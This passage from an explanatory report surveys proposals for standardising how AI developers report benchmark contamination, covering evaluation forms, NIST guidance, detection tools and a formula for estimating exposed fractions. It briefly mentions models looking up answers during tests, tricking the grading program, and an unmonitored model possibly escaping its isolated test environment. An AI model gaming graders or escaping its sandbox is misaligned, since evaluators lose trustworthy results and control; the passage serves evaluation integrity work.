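Angulo and colleagues designed the four-field form around their five types of contamination. In one field, the evaluator marks each type as "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable". The other three fields cover results for subgroups of items, how the evaluator ran the model, and whether others can generate new versions of the test.

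An evaluator who enters "unknown" should explain whether nobody outside the developer could know the answer, nobody checked, or the information is confidential. These explanations make the form usable for closed models and show readers which gaps the evaluator could have filled. For example, an outside evaluator usually can't search the training data but can review a record of what the model did during the test.

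A program checks completed forms for weak claims. In one of the researchers' examples, the evaluator claims to have controlled for the model finding answers during the test because the network was off and someone reviewed the transcripts. But nobody monitored whether the model had escaped its isolated environment. The program flags the claim, and the entry should be "unknown" under the researchers' later rules.

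The program can't check whether an evaluator is telling the truth. An entry of "controlled" doesn't show how many copies a developer's filter missed. Angulo and colleagues have not yet tested whether evaluators can complete the form reliably. They warn that evaluators could treat the form as a substitute for real checks, which they say would be worse than having no standard.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically collects published information on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks and puts it into a common format. The system doesn't ask evaluators to complete another form, because earlier forms were not widely adopted. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported results, so readers usually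 had no second result for comparison.

However, the system can't collect unpublished information. Reuel and colleagues include contamination in their list of what a good report should cover, but defer a structured field for it to future work. Until that field exists, software can't easily compare different developers' statements about contamination.

The other two forms could supply parts of a fuller report. According to Angulo and colleagues, STREAM covers details such as the prompts, the tools available to the model and the number of runs. The Contamination Transparency Card describes a benchmark at its release, so it can't record what a later model was trained on.

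### Official guidance

In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the US standards agency, published *Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations*. As Angulo and colleagues describe it, the document distinguishes between finding answers during a test, contamination of the model's training data, and tricking the program that grades the test. These distinctions help an evaluator choose a remedy. For example, isolating the model can stop it from looking up answers but won't fix a faulty grader. The distinctions do not provide a rule for measuring how much of a benchmark was in the training data.

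The EU's required summary of training content doesn't have to include this information either. In a playbook published in May 2026, OpenAI calls for outside evaluators to disclose the system they tested, its tools, how they tried to bring out its abilities and how they checked that the results were valid. A contamination check could fall under the last of these, but the playbook does not bind other developers.

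### What a standard would need

A standard would first need an agreed definition of contamination, and existing tools differ on what counts. Decon gives most of the weight to the question, Contamination Detector has a separate label for questions found without answers, and NVIDIA uses a language model to judge likely matches. Developers would also need to agree on how to treat the training questions that come with many benchmarks. The K2 team ignored matches with those questions for ARC and GSM8K. The Jais 3 team deliberately trained on the training questions from ARC, HellaSwag and DROP, with written explanations added.

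To compare detectors fairly, researchers also need shared test cases for which they know whether the model was trained on them. Mathis has published one such set, but it has only 100 mathematics problems, and it would take about 200 to reliably distinguish a detector that is right 60% of the time from one that guesses. A 2026 competition provided datasets and target models for detecting exposure to program code. Researchers would need similar sets for other subjects, for paraphrases and translations, and for models that learned the material at different stages of training.

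Outsiders can't search secret training text, so developers or an independent checker would have to run the program on the data from every stage of training. AI2 describes decon as part of preparing data for its base models, but the copied ZebraLogic puzzles were in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data.

Someone would also have to maintain the program and its list of benchmarks. Decon comes with only three benchmarks, and AI2 tells users to add the ones they need. Two teams could therefore search for different versions of the same test. The copy of decon's code page lists no published releases, so a paper that only names decon doesn't identify the exact version used. The K2 and Jais 3 teams also each added their own code.

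### One report for different rules

The main objection to a standard is that no single rule suits every benchmark, so a fixed rule could give results that are easy to compare but often wrong. A run of eight tokens means something different in Arabic than in English, and religious quotations cause many more false matches in some tests than in others. Singh and colleagues even recommended a separate cut-off for each model.

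Developers could still report their results in the same way without using the same cut-off. For tests with altered questions, for example, Angulo and colleagues prescribe a procedure but no universal threshold. For searches of training text, developers could report results under several rules, as Kim and colleagues did with the GPT-3, PaLM and Llama 2 rules, among others.

A more useful report would also measure the errors of each rule. The developer could check a random sample of the matched items by hand to estimate how many are real. Planting copies of other test items in the text would show how many the search finds. Then

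exposed fraction ≈ overlap rate × share of matches that are real / share of real copies found

Suppose a loose rule flags 12% of a benchmark, 60% of its matches are real, and it finds 90% of the planted copies. The estimated exposed fraction is 0.12 × 0.6 / 0.9, or 8%. A strict rule flags only 4%, but all its matches are real and it finds half of the planted copies. Its estimate is 0.04 × 1 / 0.5, which is also 8%, even though its overlap rate is a third of the loose rule's.

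This works only if both developers use the same definition of a real match and the planted copies resemble those in the training text. If a developer plants only exact copies, the search will look better at finding paraphrases than it is, so the report should give separate results for exact copies, light edits, paraphrases and translations. The estimates would also have margins of error. If a search finds 80 of 100 planted copies, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 87%.

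Developers could also adjust their filters to find a known set of planted copies without getting better at finding others. To prevent this, an independent organisation could keep the set private and replace it regularly.
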